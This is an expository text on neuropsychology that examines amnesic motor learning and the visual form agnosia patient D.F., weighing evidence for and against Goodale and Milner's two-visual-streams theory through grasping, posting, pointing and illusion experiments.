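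The second result is uncertain because the reported statistics imply that the gap between the men's score of 0.37 and the controls' 0.80 (where 0 is chance performance) could easily arise by chance in such small groups. The study also provides little evidence about motor skill, because the participants pressed no keys during learning and were tested on whether they recognised what they had seen. These men had lost memories of personal events but scored normally on standard memory tests, so their amnesia was much milder than L.S.J.'s.

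### Why rotary pursuit gives a different answer

The strongest evidence that amnesia can leave motor skill learning fully normal still comes from rotary pursuit. In *Sensorimotor skill learning in amnesia* (1994), Tranel, Damasio and colleagues tested 28 patients, far more than the studies of L.S.J. or finger sequences did, and all of them learned the task normally. The researchers concluded "unequivocally" that this kind of learning does not need the temporal lobe structures the patients had lost.

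Rotary pursuit makes few of the demands that gave L.S.J. trouble. The disc is always in view and keeps moving in the same way. The person does not have to work out what the stylus does, choose between two ways of moving or abandon one that has stopped working. L.S.J. also did well when the robot pushed her hand steadily in one direction, and her inflexibility appeared only when conditions changed. One could test for the same inflexibility in rotary pursuit by reversing the turntable after several days of practice and measuring how long patients kept leading the disc in the old direction.

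Boswell's normal retention of the skill is harder to reconcile with the idea that consolidation generally requires the hippocampus. Schapiro and colleagues allow that the hippocampus may matter for typing because typing involves a sequence, and they note that researchers do not know whether sleep improves performance on many of the classic tasks. If sleep does not improve rotary pursuit, healthy people would have had no overnight gain that Boswell lacked.

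## D.F.: posting a card through a slot she could not describe

D.F. fails to report things she is looking at, whereas H.M., E.P. and the other amnesic patients failed to report past events. Forgetting therefore cannot explain the gap between what D.F. does and what she reports.

### The accident and what she can see

In 1988, D.F. passed out from accidental carbon monoxide poisoning while showering in a newly renovated cottage. Her partner found her in time and rushed her to hospital. Whitwell and colleagues report that when she came out of her coma, she could not recognise common objects, her friends or her husband by sight. She improved somewhat over the next few weeks, but the visual form agnosia remained.

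Her eyesight is good in the sense that an optician would test. She sees colour and movement and can walk about without bumping into things, but objects look like a jumble to her, according to Jenny Read Research's *Stereoscopic vision in the absence of the lateral occipital cortex*. Milner, Perrett and colleagues (1991), in *Perception and action in 'visual form agnosia'*, found that her intelligence and her ability to recognise things by touch had also largely survived. (This is David Milner, not the Brenda Milner who tested H.M.) Besides her difficulties with shape and orientation, she had trouble judging how much light a surface reflects. She also seemed unaware of the patterns most people see in similar or neatly aligned elements, such as the line in a row of dots. Yet she could still read many whole words.

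David Milner and Melvyn Goodale write in *One brain*, an article for the British Psychological Society, that D.F. closely resembled an earlier patient, Mr S., whom other researchers had described in the late 1960s. He too had trouble telling even quite simple geometric shapes apart.

### The slot

D.F. could grasp a pencil whose position she could not describe. According to extracts from Goodale and Milner's book *Sight Unseen* on the website book excerptise, the researchers took the pencil back and offered it again horizontally, vertically and at a slant, and she grasped it perfectly every time.

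A slot makes a more exact test than a pencil, because the experimenter can set its angle precisely and record how far the patient's hand differs from it. *How do the two visual streams interact with each other?* (Milner, 2017) describes an upright disc with a large slot, which the experimenters turned to a new angle at random. When D.F. tried to state the angle or show it in some other way, her answers had little or no relation to the slot. But she could put her hand or a card into it without difficulty from about an arm's length away.

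Goodale, Milner and colleagues (1991), in *A neurological dissociation between perceiving objects and grasping them*, also compared posting with matching. For matching, D.F. kept her arm still and turned a hand-held card until it seemed to match the slot's angle. She could not do this, yet she posted the same card accurately. Matching needs no words, so a speech problem cannot explain her failure. A wrist problem cannot explain it either, since posting required her to turn the same card with the same hand.

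Researchers measure accuracy on both tasks as the angle between the card and the slot. A slot looks the same after half a turn, so the error cannot exceed 90 degrees, and answers unrelated to the slot will be off by 45 degrees on average. D.F.'s matching errors should have averaged about 45 degrees.

Posting leaves much less room for error. Hesse, Bonnesen and colleagues (2021), in *Card posting does not rely on visual orientation*, used a slot 12 centimetres long and 3 wide, and a card whose leading edge was 11.5 centimetres long and 1 thick. If the card is in the middle of the slot but tilted by an angle $\theta$, it fits only when

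$$11.5\sin\theta + \cos\theta \le 3$$

which means that the tilt can be at most about 10 degrees in either direction. D.F.'s slot may have been more or less forgiving, but a person who was guessing would hit the disc most of the time with a slot like this one.

Video recordings show that D.F.'s hand began to rotate in the right direction as soon as it left the starting position. She must have been using what she saw of the slot from a distance, rather than pushing the card against the disc and letting the edges of the slot turn it.

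### Does posting require seeing the angle?

Hesse and colleagues doubt that posting and matching both test the ability to see the slot's angle. They think people may post a card by keeping its edges clear of the slot's edges, much as someone steers a tray through a narrow doorway. The card would then end up at the right angle without the person having to work out what that angle is.

Their evidence comes from healthy people. In an earlier study, they used a wider slot and a card only slightly smaller than the slot, and about half the participants posted the card diagonally, which gave its edges more room. The 2021 experiments relied on the fact that people generally judge vertical and horizontal lines more accurately than slanted ones. If posting depends on seeing the slot's angle, people should post less accurately when the slot is slanted. Participants were less accurate with slanted slots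 when they matched the slot's angle, but not when they posted the card. Their posting errors depended mainly on how far they had to turn the card.

The bias still did not appear when Hesse and colleagues had people post the card from memory after a delay. They added the delay because defenders of two visual systems could reply that the system for action is free of this bias, but they expect action after a delay to rely on ordinary perception.

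If they are right, D.F. may have failed at matching and succeeded at posting partly because the tasks require different information. This fits Milner's report that she can reach accurately for single items spread out in front of her but has a severe deficit in perceiving how the items are arranged. A slot's angle, unlike the position of each end, depends on where the two ends lie relative to each other. Even so, she was using visual information about the slot that she could not turn into a report of its angle.

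Her errors with a T-shaped slot are harder to explain by avoidance of edges. Goodale and others asked her to post a T-shaped object through the slot. She succeeded on about half the trials, and her errors were almost always about 90 degrees. She seems to have lined the object up with one bar of the T without taking account of the other. Someone only trying to keep the edges apart would have no obvious reason to choose an angle at which they collide. Milner suggests that, without help from the parts of the brain that recognise shapes, she can match her wrist to only one main direction at a time. When she reached for a cross, which has no single main direction, she held her wrist in much the same position however the experimenters turned the cross.

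D.F. also turned her wrist correctly in advance when she picked up rectangular blocks lying at different angles, a task with no slot to avoid. She may still have been aiming her finger and thumb at two separate points, so the experiment does not prove that she was using the angle itself.

### Blocks of equal area

The next experiments tested whether she could use an object's width. They used the plain blocks of equal surface area mentioned earlier. These are called Efron blocks after the psychologist Robert Efron, who had examined Mr S. and devised shapes of this kind. If every block has a top of 25 square centimetres, for example, one might be 5 by 5 centimetres, another 4 by 6.25 and a third 2.5 by 10, so the blocks differ in shape but not in area.

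As healthy people reach for a block, they open the finger and thumb wider than they need to, then close them on it. The gap is largest about three-quarters of the way there. If $g$ is this maximum opening and $w$ is the width of the block, the results lie close to a straight line,

$$g = a + b\,w$$

and the slope $b$ is the measure of grip scaling. With a slope of 0.8, a block that is one centimetre wider makes the hand open 0.8 centimetres more. With a slope of zero, the hand opens by the same amount on average for every block. The constant $a$ allows for the extra opening that keeps the fingers from knocking the block.

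D.F. opened her hand wider when reaching for wider blocks. Her hand was open widest before she touched the block, so she could not have been adjusting to its width by feel. On separate trials, she estimated the width with her finger and thumb. The slope of her estimates against the actual widths was essentially zero, whereas perfect estimates would have a slope of 1. Her estimates of the same block also varied greatly, so she was not giving one safe answer every time.

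The result held up when Whitwell and colleagues compared her slopes with those of healthy people in several studies over two decades, all with blocks straight ahead of her and her hand in view. Her grasping slopes were always well above zero, though somewhat shallower than the controls'. Her estimates stayed at chance, while the controls' were almost perfect. The difference between her grasping and estimation slopes was far outside the healthy range.

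She could also adjust her hand to an object's width and angle at the same time. Milner reports that she grasped flat blocks of various sizes, lying at various angles, as accurately as healthy people did.

### Pebbles with no obvious place to hold them

A rectangular block has parallel sides, so almost any grip will work once the hand is at the right angle and open far enough. Goodale, Meenan and colleagues (1994), in *Separate neural pathways for the visual analysis of object shape*, wanted a task in which D.F. had to take account of an object's whole outline. They cut twelve smooth, irregular shapes like flat pebbles from thin wood and painted them white. They based the shapes on templates for testing two-fingered robots.

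The researchers also tested R.V., a 55-year-old woman with optic ataxia, which impairs reaching and grasping more than perception. Strokes had damaged the back of both her parietal lobes. In a test of object recognition, she named all 20 line drawings, while D.F. named only two, probably because the drawings had no colour or texture to help her.

In the perceptual task, each woman looked at two pebbles side by side and said whether they had the same shape. In one version, matching pebbles lay at the same angle, and in the other the experimenters turned one of them. In the grasping task, participants wore inked rubber thimbles, a different colour for each digit, so that the finger and thumb left marks where they first touched the edge. Participants kept their eyes closed between trials, then opened them and picked up the pebble.

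| Task | D.F. | R.V. | Healthy woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same or different, pebbles at the same angle | Chance | 90% correct | 100% correct |
| Same or different, one pebble turned | Chance | 80% correct | 100% correct |
| Picking up a pebble | Stable grip | Often an unstable grip | Stable grip |

Goodale and colleagues measured how good a grip was by drawing a line between the two marks and finding its distance $d$ from the pebble's centre of mass. When a pebble of mass $m$ hangs from the grip, gravity twists it with a turning force of $mgd$, where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, so a good grip has a $d$ close to zero. D.F.'s distances were similar to the healthy woman's, and R.V.'s were significantly larger. R.V. corrected her grip after touching the pebble.

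D.F. also tended to grip the pebbles across their narrowest or widest part, and to put her fingers where the edge curved in or out most sharply. When the experimenters turned a pebble, she changed her grip in the same way as the healthy woman did. These details are better evidence that the outline was guiding her hand than a small distance alone, because a person who aimed for the middle of the pebble would also score well on distance.

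Together the two women show a double dissociation with the same pebbles. That makes it hard to argue that D.F. picked them up successfully only because grasping is easier than judging shapes.

### Twenty new controls

In 1994, Goodale and colleagues described D.F.'s control of her hand as "intact", but they had compared her with only one healthy woman. Crawford and colleagues' test for a deficit requires more than one control, because a standard deviation can't be calculated from a single score. If the healthy woman was clumsier than most, D.F. could have matched her and still been impaired.

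Himmelbach, Boehme and Karnath (2012), in *20 years later*, supplied a proper comparison for D.F.'s original results. According to Jarrett (2012), in *Doubts cast on the influential dual-stream theory of visual processing*, they repeated the three main tasks with 20 healthy women whose average age was 36.5, about D.F.'s age when she did them. They did not test D.F. again.

When D.F. picked up Efron blocks, the correlation between her grip and the block's width was within the normal range. She was slightly but significantly worse than the controls at posting the card, and she chose less suitable grasp points on the pebbles.

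The normal correlations seem to conflict with the shallower slopes that Whitwell and colleagues found. They are compatible because a correlation measures how regularly the grip follows the width, and a slope measures how much it changes. If $r$ is the correlation and $s_g$ and $s_w$ are the standard deviations of grip and width, then

$$b = r\,\frac{s_g}{s_w}$$

Suppose a healthy person opens her hand to 6.0, 6.8, 7.6 and 8.4 centimetres for blocks 2, 3, 4 and 5 centimetres wide, and a patient opens hers to 6.0, 6.4, 6.8 and 7.2. Hand opening correlates perfectly with block width in both people, but the patient's slope is half as steep. A normal correlation therefore does not show that D.F.'s grip scaling is normal.

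Researchers disagree about how serious her problems with action are. Whitwell, Goodale and Milner call them slight. Goodale and Milner also proposed the theory of separate visual systems, which relies partly on her case. Jarrett reports that Himmelbach and colleagues considered her severely impaired at reaching and grasping, although they accepted that she was far worse at perceptual tasks.

Part of the disagreement may be about what to compare her errors with. Healthy people find these actions so easy that their scores hardly vary, so even a small error can be many standard deviations from the average. In an invented example, 20 controls are out by an average of 4 degrees when they post a card, with a standard deviation of 1, and by an average of 6 degrees when they match its angle, with a standard deviation of 2. A patient is out by 8 degrees when posting and 45 when matching.

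By Crawford and colleagues' method, any posting error above about 5.8 degrees is a deficit, so this patient clearly has one. She would still get the card through Hesse and colleagues' slot if she centred it. Her deficit in matching is much larger. She is 39 degrees worse than the controls at matching and 4 degrees worse at posting, and if the controls' scores on the two tasks have a correlation of 0.5, the test for a difference gives

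$$t = \frac{39-4}{\sqrt{(2^2+1^2-2\times0.5\times2\times1)\times\frac{21}{20}}} \approx 19.7$$

when anything above about 2.1 would be significant. This is a strong dissociation, and D.F.'s real results have the same form. Himmelbach and colleagues acknowledged that they met the criterion.

The comparison with the new controls has its own weakness, because they did a copy of the original tasks in another laboratory some twenty years later. A slightly easier slot or a different way of marking grasp points could have produced a small difference from D.F., but hardly the enormous difference between her actions and her reports. The shallower grip slopes also come from other studies with their own controls, so the evidence that her actions are not quite normal does not depend on the 2012 comparison alone.

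"Intact" is therefore too strong, and so is "virtually to perfection", the description of her card posting in the caption to Macmillan's textbook figure *Testing Visual Form Agnosia*. Her success also depends on the objects being fairly simple. When experimenters gave her transparent discs with three holes, for the thumb and two fingers, she could not adjust the opening or angle of her hand to fit them. With two holes, she got the angle right but not the opening.

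Jarrett mentions another of the 2012 criticisms, that the early studies did not report how quickly D.F. reacted or moved. If she was slower than healthy people, she might have been making up for a difficulty that her accuracy did not reveal. Whitwell (2015), in *A Kinematic Analysis of Visual and Haptic Contributions to Precision Grasping*, later recorded her movements and concluded that they were normal as long as her hand met something solid at the end of the reach. But most of these experiments placed the object straight in front of her, and she makes gross errors when she points at something off to the side of where she is looking.

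## The two-visual-streams account and the evidence for and against it

In 1992 Goodale and Milner proposed that D.F. could grasp objects she could not describe because the brain has one visual pathway for perceiving objects and another for acting on them. They were revising an older theory based largely on work with monkeys.

### From "what" and "where" to perception and action

Most signals from the eyes enter the cortex at the primary visual cortex, at the back of the brain. Two broad routes lead from there. The ventral stream runs to the lower part of the temporal lobe, and the dorsal stream runs to the back of the parietal lobe.

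*Understanding Cortical Streams from a Computational Perspective* (Han and Sereno, 2024) reports that by the late nineteenth century, researchers had noticed that primates with parietal damage had trouble locating objects, while those with temporal lobe damage had trouble telling objects apart. In 1982 Leslie Ungerleider and Mortimer Mishkin combined a large body of such evidence with their own findings and proposed that the ventral stream identifies objects and the dorsal stream locates them.

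D.F. does not fit this division well. A block's width is a property of the block, not of its location, so someone who has lost the "what" pathway should be unable to use width for anything. D.F. could not report the width, but she opened her hand to match it. Goodale and Milner kept the two pathways but proposed that the ventral stream provides vision for perception and the dorsal stream provides vision for action. Marotta and Goodale explain that, in this theory, both streams process the features of objects as well as their locations, but transform the information differently because perception and action require different things.

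The connections of the two streams give some support to the change. Milner points out that the dorsal stream has direct pathways to structures that control the eye muscles and limbs. The ventral stream has few or none, and connects instead with areas involved in memory, emotion and social behaviour.

Recordings from monkeys also count against a strict split between "what" and "where", because neurons in both streams respond to shape and position, though with different precision. Han and Sereno describe experiments in which researchers could work out an object's location almost perfectly from a group of dorsal neurons, but only roughly from a group of ventral ones, which indicated relations such as "above" or "next to". The ventral neurons were better at distinguishing similar shapes. This is roughly what Goodale and Milner's theory predicts, since reaching for a cup requires its exact distance,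 while recognising a face may require only rough relations, such as the nose being above the mouth.

Researchers disagree about how shape information gets into the dorsal stream. Milner thinks at least some of it comes from the ventral stream. Han and Sereno trained one artificial neural network to identify a figure and a separate one to find its position and orientation. Each network also retained some of the information the other was trained to extract, even though the two were not connected. So the dorsal stream might produce its own shape information, though this result doesn't establish that it does.

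### Different coordinates and different timing

To pick up a cup, a person needs to know where it is relative to their hand. Psychologists call this egocentric information. To recognise the cup, it is more useful to know how its parts are arranged relative to each other, for instance that the handle is on the side. This is allocentric information, and it stays the same if the person steps to the left, even though the cup's position relative to their hand changes.

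The difference in coordinates leads to a difference in timing. Egocentric information goes out of date whenever the eyes, head or body moves, so the brain does better to work it out just before a movement than to store it. Recognition depends on comparing what a person sees now with what they saw days or years ago, so it needs information that lasts. Goodale and Milner therefore expect people who act on an object after a delay to rely on the ventral stream.

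Milner describes a test of this in healthy people that used magnetic pulses to disrupt small areas of the brain. Pulses to the anterior intraparietal area, part of the dorsal stream, interfered with both immediate and delayed grasping. Pulses to the lateral occipital area, part of the ventral stream, interfered only with delayed grasping. This evidence is valuable because it does not depend on D.F. or any other patient with untidy brain damage.

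### Scans of D.F.'s brain

Goodale and Milner inferred from D.F.'s behaviour that her ventral stream was badly damaged and her dorsal stream largely spared. In *Ventral occipital lesions impair object recognition but not object-directed grasping* (2003), Thomas James and colleagues tested this inference with functional MRI scans, which measure brain activity indirectly by tracking changes in blood flow.

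D.F. first looked at line drawings of common objects and at scrambled versions of them. In healthy people, the lateral occipital area responds differently to the two, but D.F.'s showed no such difference, and a detailed structural scan showed damage to this area on both sides of her brain. Coloured and greyscale pictures, which she can identify more often, produced some activity in her ventral stream, but it was more widespread than in healthy people and did not include the lateral occipital area.

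She then reached for objects in the scanner and either grasped them or only touched them. An area in the anterior intraparietal sulcus, a groove in the parietal lobe, was more active when she grasped the objects than when she only touched them, as in the healthy participants. Her lateral occipital area had stopped working, so it could hardly have supplied the shape information for her grasps.

The magnetic-pulse experiments indicate that healthy people need this area for grasping. It is reasonable to suppose that D.F. does too, but activity in the area does not prove it, and nobody has shown it in her case.

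It is also hard to say which part of D.F.'s damage caused her agnosia. Almost all the cases of visual form agnosia reported by 2009 were in people who had inhaled a poisonous gas, mostly carbon monoxide, which causes widespread brain damage. Karnath, Rüter and colleagues (2009), in *The Anatomy of Object Recognition*, therefore studied J.S., who developed the condition after a stroke. His damage was nearer the midline than the lateral occipital area is, and they suggested that these inner areas matter more for recognising shapes.

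The case of another man with agnosia, M.S., gives some support to the original view. (He is not the M.S. who solved the Tower of Hanoi.) He could tell shapes apart but was at chance with textures, while D.F. had the opposite pattern. Brain scans showed activity in the outer part of M.S.'s ventral stream when he judged shapes, and in the inner part of D.F.'s when she judged textures. J.S. may have lost something else that shape recognition needs, such as a connection to the lateral occipital area. All three patients had damage in the ventral stream, so the disagreement over which area is responsible does little to weaken the broader theory.

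### Optic ataxia as the reverse case

Goodale and Milner's theory predicts that people with dorsal damage should perceive objects well but act on them badly. They found this pattern in optic ataxia. One patient, R.V., named every line drawing but gripped the wooden pebbles badly. Reviews still present optic ataxia and visual form agnosia this way. *The “What” and “How” of Pantomime Actions*, for example, contrasts D.F. with people who can describe what they see fluently but have severe difficulty acting on it.

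Most people with optic ataxia have a narrower problem than this description suggests. They often reach fairly well for things they look straight at, but miss things they see out of the corner of the eye. Whitwell and colleagues cite a study in which Karnath and Perenin compared 16 people who had optic ataxia after damage to one side of the brain with people whose parietal damage had not caused it. The damage that distinguished the group with optic ataxia was mainly in the parieto-occipital cortex, where the parietal and occipital lobes meet, and in the nearby precuneus. All 16 misreached for targets in the outer part of the visual field on the side opposite their damage.

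Large dorsal lesions on both sides of the brain affect perception too. *Seeing without a Scene* describes people with Bálint's syndrome, which can follow such damage. They recognise an object they are looking at but do not know where it is and do not see the objects around it. These patients have lost part of their conscious view of the scene, which counts against the view that the dorsal stream serves only action. The older "where" label for the stream describes their difficulty rather well.

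### Pointing at what she was not looking at

The contrast between D.F. and people with optic ataxia became less clear in 2012, when Constanze Hesse, Keira Ball and Thomas Schenk found that D.F. also reached and grasped badly when she was not looking directly at the target. They had tested only her right hand, but in *Pointing in Visual Periphery* (2014) they tested both and compared her with nine healthy women of about her age.

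Participants sat 50 centimetres from a touch screen and pointed at red dots that appeared about 5, 11 or 17 centimetres from its centre. Each dot vanished as soon as the participant lifted a finger to point. In one condition, participants could look wherever they liked. In the other, they had to keep looking at a cross in the centre, and a camera tracked their eyes to make sure they did.

When D.F. could look at the dots, she pointed as accurately as the other women with either hand, except with her right hand at the farthest dots on the right, probably because she is partly blind in the lower right of her visual field. When she had to look at the cross, she was much less accurate. She pointed too close to the centre, and her errors grew as the dots got farther out. At the middle and far distances she was significantly worse than the controls with both hands and on both sides. At the nearest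 distance she was mostly within the normal range.

Hesse and Schenk (2013), in *Grasping and Pointing in Visual Periphery*, first suggested that D.F.'s errors came from her ventral damage rather than dorsal damage. One-sided dorsal damage usually affects one hand or one side of the visual field more than the other, but her errors were similar on both, and her only known parietal lesion was on the left. A new analysis of her scans then showed that the cortex was abnormally thin in the parietal lobes on both sides. In 2014, Hesse and colleagues therefore interpreted the symmetrical errors as optic ataxia from damage on both sides.

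They concluded that an intact dorsal stream could not explain D.F.'s good performance, because hers was damaged. They suggested instead that people normally combine many cues to guide a movement, and that D.F. relies on those she still has. One such cue is the direction of her gaze. If she is looking at a dot, she can use the position of her eyes to point to it, but this does not help when she has to look at the cross.

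D.F.'s gaze could well explain her pointing, but it explains her grasping less well, because she would look at the same place for two blocks in the same position even if one were twice as wide. She would need another cue to open her hand by the right amount, and that cue would have to be visual, since she opens her hand before she touches the block.

Whitwell and colleagues accept that D.F. has dorsal damage. They report that her most recent scans show lesions of the parieto-occipital cortex on both sides and that the damage has grown since her first published scan. But they think this damage explains only her misreaching in peripheral vision. The parieto-occipital cortex showed little or no activity when she reached in the scanner, whereas the anterior intraparietal area was active when she grasped. There is also evidence that the brain uses partly different networks to reach for things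 in central and peripheral vision.

D.F. also fails to scale her grip to objects in peripheral vision, which could be because her grasping is damaged or because she has a problem with reaching. Whitwell and colleagues compare her with M.H., who has optic ataxia after damage to the parieto-occipital cortex on one side. He also opened his hand wrongly when he reached for objects on his affected side, but his grip was normal when the objects were so close that he did not need to reach. His grasping problem therefore seems to have resulted from his reaching problem. D.F. would need to do the same test to show whether hers has the same cause.

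Hesse and colleagues had anticipated this kind of reply. They argue that D.F.'s errors are at least as large as those of most people with well-documented optic ataxia. If such errors are the main evidence that the dorsal stream controls action, Goodale and Milner cannot call them a serious dorsal deficit in other patients and a minor one in D.F. They must either accept that D.F., their best example of pure ventral damage, also has optic ataxia, or stop using optic ataxia as evidence of what dorsal damage does.

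Goodale and Milner can accept that D.F. has both kinds of damage and keep their theory, but they have to state it more narrowly. D.F. and people with optic ataxia do not show a double dissociation in peripheral pointing, because they all fail at it. R.V. and D.F. still show one for objects straight in front of them, such as the pebbles. The evidence for vision for action therefore comes mostly from grasping, and it implicates the front part of the intraparietal sulcus, not the dorsal stream as a whole.

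### Nearer to the finger or nearer to the cross

Schenk had already proposed a more radical alternative in 2006, that D.F. might fail at perceptual tasks only because they usually require allocentric information. Goodale and Milner's theory contrasts perception with action, and also allocentric with egocentric information, but most tests of D.F. vary both at once. Matching the angle of a slot is a perceptual task and depends on how the ends of the slot lie relative to each other, while grasping is an action and depends on where things are relative to the hand.

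To separate the two explanations, Schenk needed a perceptual task that used egocentric information. According to Frith (2025), in *Sharing the World*, he asked D.F. to judge which of two dots was nearer to her finger, or which was nearer to a cross. Both are perceptual judgements about distance, but only the second requires her to relate one thing on the display to another. Schenk also gave her movement tasks of both kinds.

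| Task | If she has lost perception | If she has lost relative position | D.F.'s result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge which dot is nearer to her finger | Impaired | Normal | Normal |
| Judge which dot is nearer to the cross | Impaired | Impaired | Impaired |
| Move, using position relative to her hand | Normal | Normal | Normal |
| Move, using position relative to another object | Normal, unless such movements also need perception | Impaired | Impaired |

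The result in the last row does not help decide between the accounts, because Goodale and Milner think that a movement based on allocentric information needs help from the ventral stream. Schenk's case depends mostly on the first row, where D.F. succeeded at a perceptual judgement.

D.F. may have had a way around the judgement, however, because she is good at using her actions to find out what she cannot see. When Dijkerman and Milner asked her to copy lines drawn at various angles, she did surprisingly well, and they noticed that she first traced each line in the air. When they told her to stop tracing, she still did far better than chance. She explained that she imagined tracing the line and then drew it quickly before the imagined movement faded. When they made her copy each line as soon as it appeared, her lines had no relation to the originals.

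In Schenk's task, D.F. could similarly have imagined moving her finger to each dot and chosen the shorter movement. If so, her correct answers came from the system for action and do not show that her perception was normal. It would have been harder to use this strategy with the cross, because her finger was not on it. An experimenter could test this possibility by asking D.F. to answer immediately, as Dijkerman and Milner did with the lines. If D.F. could still choose the dot nearer to her finger, Schenk's explanation would be much stronger.

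The relative-position account also has to explain how D.F. grasps a block, since its width is the distance between two edges. She may aim her finger at one edge and her thumb at the other without working out the distance between them. Her failure with the transparent discs seems to count against this, because with two holes she had only two places to aim at, yet she could not open her hand by the right amount. But Milner reports a later experiment in which she scaled her grip to the separation between two objects as well as she did to the width of one. Her trouble with the discs may therefore come from having to put her fingers into holes, an unusual way to pick something up. If so, her failure with them is weak evidence about whether she can use relative position.

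The distinction between egocentric and allocentric information does not divide the two streams neatly either. Ungerleider and Mishkin's theory relied partly on a test in which monkeys had to choose whichever of two food wells was nearer to a marker. The test is much like Schenk's question about the cross, and the monkeys that did badly on it had parietal damage. This kind of judgement may need both streams. If it does, a patient's failure is weak evidence about which stream they have lost.

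Frith concludes from Schenk's result that D.F. has no conscious experience of shape because she has no allocentric representation of it. His view keeps part of Goodale and Milner's idea, since it still links her deficit to conscious vision. But it implies that her failures depend on the kind of spatial information a task requires, and that she should be able to report what she sees when egocentric information is enough.

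### Grasping discs that look bigger than they are

Goodale and Milner's theory also makes a prediction about people with healthy brains. If perception and action use different visual information, an illusion might change how large an object looks without changing how far the hand opens to grasp it.

Salvatore Aglioti, Joseph DeSouza and Goodale tested the two-streams account in 1995 with the Ebbinghaus illusion, in which a disc looks larger when small circles surround it than when large circles do. They used thin solid discs that people could pick up. The illusion affected people's judgements of the discs' sizes, but as they reached, their hands opened mainly according to the true sizes. This result became one of the best-known pieces of evidence for the account.

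The experiment compared two tasks that were not well matched. People judged the discs by comparing two of them, each with its own ring of circles, so both rings could add to the illusion, but they grasped only one disc at a time. In 2000 Volker Franz and colleagues reported that the illusion affected grasping as much as perception when they matched the tasks. They also found that comparing two discs directly produces a larger illusion than the sum of the effects on each disc alone.

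The size of an effect also depends on how strongly a measure responds to real changes in size. The slope of hand opening against real width is usually below 1 when people grasp, but often above 1 when they show a width with finger and thumb. If an illusion changes the opening by $\Delta$ and the slope for real size is $b$, then the equivalent change in real size is

$$s = \frac{\Delta}{b}$$

Suppose that for each millimetre added to a disc's width, people open the hand 0.8 millimetres wider when grasping it and 1.3 millimetres wider when showing its width (slopes of 0.8 and 1.3). If the illusion also makes them open the hand 0.8 millimetres wider when grasping and 1.3 millimetres wider when showing the width, its effect in both tasks is equivalent to making the disc one millimetre wider. Comparing the uncorrected figures would make the second effect look much larger and suggest a dissociation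 where there was none.

Supporters of two visual systems also suggested that any effect of the illusion on grasping might occur because people treat the circles around the disc as obstacles and change their grip to keep their fingers clear of them. Karl Kopiske and colleagues tested this in 2016 with 144 people in four laboratories, repeating the earlier experiments on obstacle avoidance and adding further conditions. They found that the illusion does affect grasping and that obstacle avoidance cannot explain the effect.

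This is far stronger evidence than the original experiment, and it is no longer safe to say that the hand is immune to the Ebbinghaus illusion. In 2017 Milner still wrote that size illusions have little or no effect on how far the hand opens, citing the 1995 result and a 2008 study by Tzvi Ganel and others. In that study, people grasped two objects of slightly different lengths in a display that made the longer one look shorter. They opened the hand wider for the longer object, even when they thought it was the shorter one. That is hard to explain if the same estimate of size guides both the judgement and the grasp. But the study used a different illusion, and it does not disprove the effect that Kopiske and colleagues measured.

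Milner also points out that illusions affect how hard people grip an object as they lift it. He would expect this, because people judge an object's weight from what they have learned about objects of its size, and he thinks the ventral stream provides that knowledge. Results from D.F. and S.B., another patient with visual form agnosia, fit this explanation. Most people who lift two equally heavy objects feel that the smaller one is heavier. D.F. and S.B. showed no significant illusion of this kind when they judged size by sight, but they showed a strong one when they were blindfolded and felt the objects.

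Some studies found that size illusions affect grasping with the left hand but hardly affect grasping with the right, so researchers suggested that the left hand relies more on the ventral stream. If it does, D.F.'s left hand should be clumsier than her right. In the pointing experiment by Hesse and colleagues, she pointed as accurately with her left hand as the controls did when she could look at the dots. When she had to look at the cross, her left hand was more variable than theirs on some trials, but in that condition she pointed badly with both hands.

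### A man who grasps more slowly when the colour is gone

Much of the theory depends on D.F., so other people with visual form agnosia are important, but there are few of them. Lederer, Fimm and colleagues (2025), in *Differential affection of the visual information sub-streams*, cite a review of 21 people with visual agnosia, 19 of whom could not recognise line drawings and 14 of whom still saw colour normally. They add a new patient, A.C., whose heart stopped in 2010, when he was a 29-year-old student. He can cook, shop, catch a ball and ride a bicycle in safe places, but he has to identify many objects by their colour, surface and details. He recognised a lemon by its colour and texture, but mistook an apple painted black for a ball with a stem.

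Lederer and colleagues asked A.C. and 11 healthy men to pick up 52 everyday objects. Half the objects had their natural colours and half were matt black. On some trials the men grasped the object immediately and then named it, and on others they named it first.

| | A.C. | Healthy men |
|---|---|---|
| Naturally coloured objects named correctly | 100% | 100% |
| Black objects named correctly | 15% | 100% |
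| Time to reach and grasp, natural colours | 2.07 seconds | 0.93 seconds |
| Time to reach and grasp, black | 2.43 seconds | 0.97 seconds |

A.C. was slow with all objects and even slower with black ones. He opened his hand a normal amount relative to the size of his final grip, except when he had to grasp a black object immediately. He then opened it too wide, as people do when they want to be safe. Lederer and colleagues suggest that colour helps the dorsal stream guide the hand, either directly or through the ventral stream.

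He might also have been slow because he did not know what he was picking up. People reach more cautiously for an unfamiliar object, and a black apple was unfamiliar to A.C. in a way it was not to the healthy men. The experiment doesn't distinguish this explanation from a direct use of colour in controlling the hand. Plain blocks of different colours would give a better test because they have no identity to guess.

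A.C. is also a less clear case of dissociation than D.F. Lederer and colleagues report that he could match the angle of his hand to a slot in a rotating disc. If he did this without reaching for the slot, his perception of orientation is better than that of D.F., who cannot do this. The extent of his brain damage is also uncertain, because his only MRI scan was taken 18 days after his heart stopped, when his brain was still swollen, and he later received an implant that made further MRI scans impossible.

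S.B. provides a closer parallel to D.F. Both patients were tested on grasping a flat square tilted towards or away from them. D.F. turned her hand to match the tilt normally when she used both eyes, but did much worse with one eye covered. S.B.'s results were similar. With one eye, people have to judge tilt from cues such as perspective, which D.F. cannot use. This suggests that the dorsal stream can work out tilt by itself when it has information from both eyes, but otherwise needs the ventral stream.

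### Traffic between the streams

Milner objects to the common belief that he and Goodale proposed two independent streams. He points to a passage in their first book (1995) that says the streams should cooperate. He also argues that many experiments with D.F. show what happens when the dorsal stream stops getting help from the ventral stream.

D.F. has trouble with a T-shaped slot, with one-eyed grasping and with everyday tools. When she picks up a tool or a piece of cutlery, she opens and turns her hand correctly but may grasp the object in a way that does not suit its use. On Milner's account, the dorsal stream can direct her hand to a handle-sized part of the object, but the ventral stream normally provides the knowledge of what the object is for. Healthy people make this mistake more often when they have to remember words at the same time.

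Information also seems to travel in the other direction, from action to perceptual report. Schenk and Milner showed D.F. a square or an oblong block and asked her which it was. She was at chance when she only looked, but better than chance when she answered while grasping the block. Further tests showed that the feel of her hand moving did not explain the improvement. The improvement disappeared when the objects had the same width and differed only in shape. Grasping had therefore given her information about width, which she could use to answer without seeing the shape any better.

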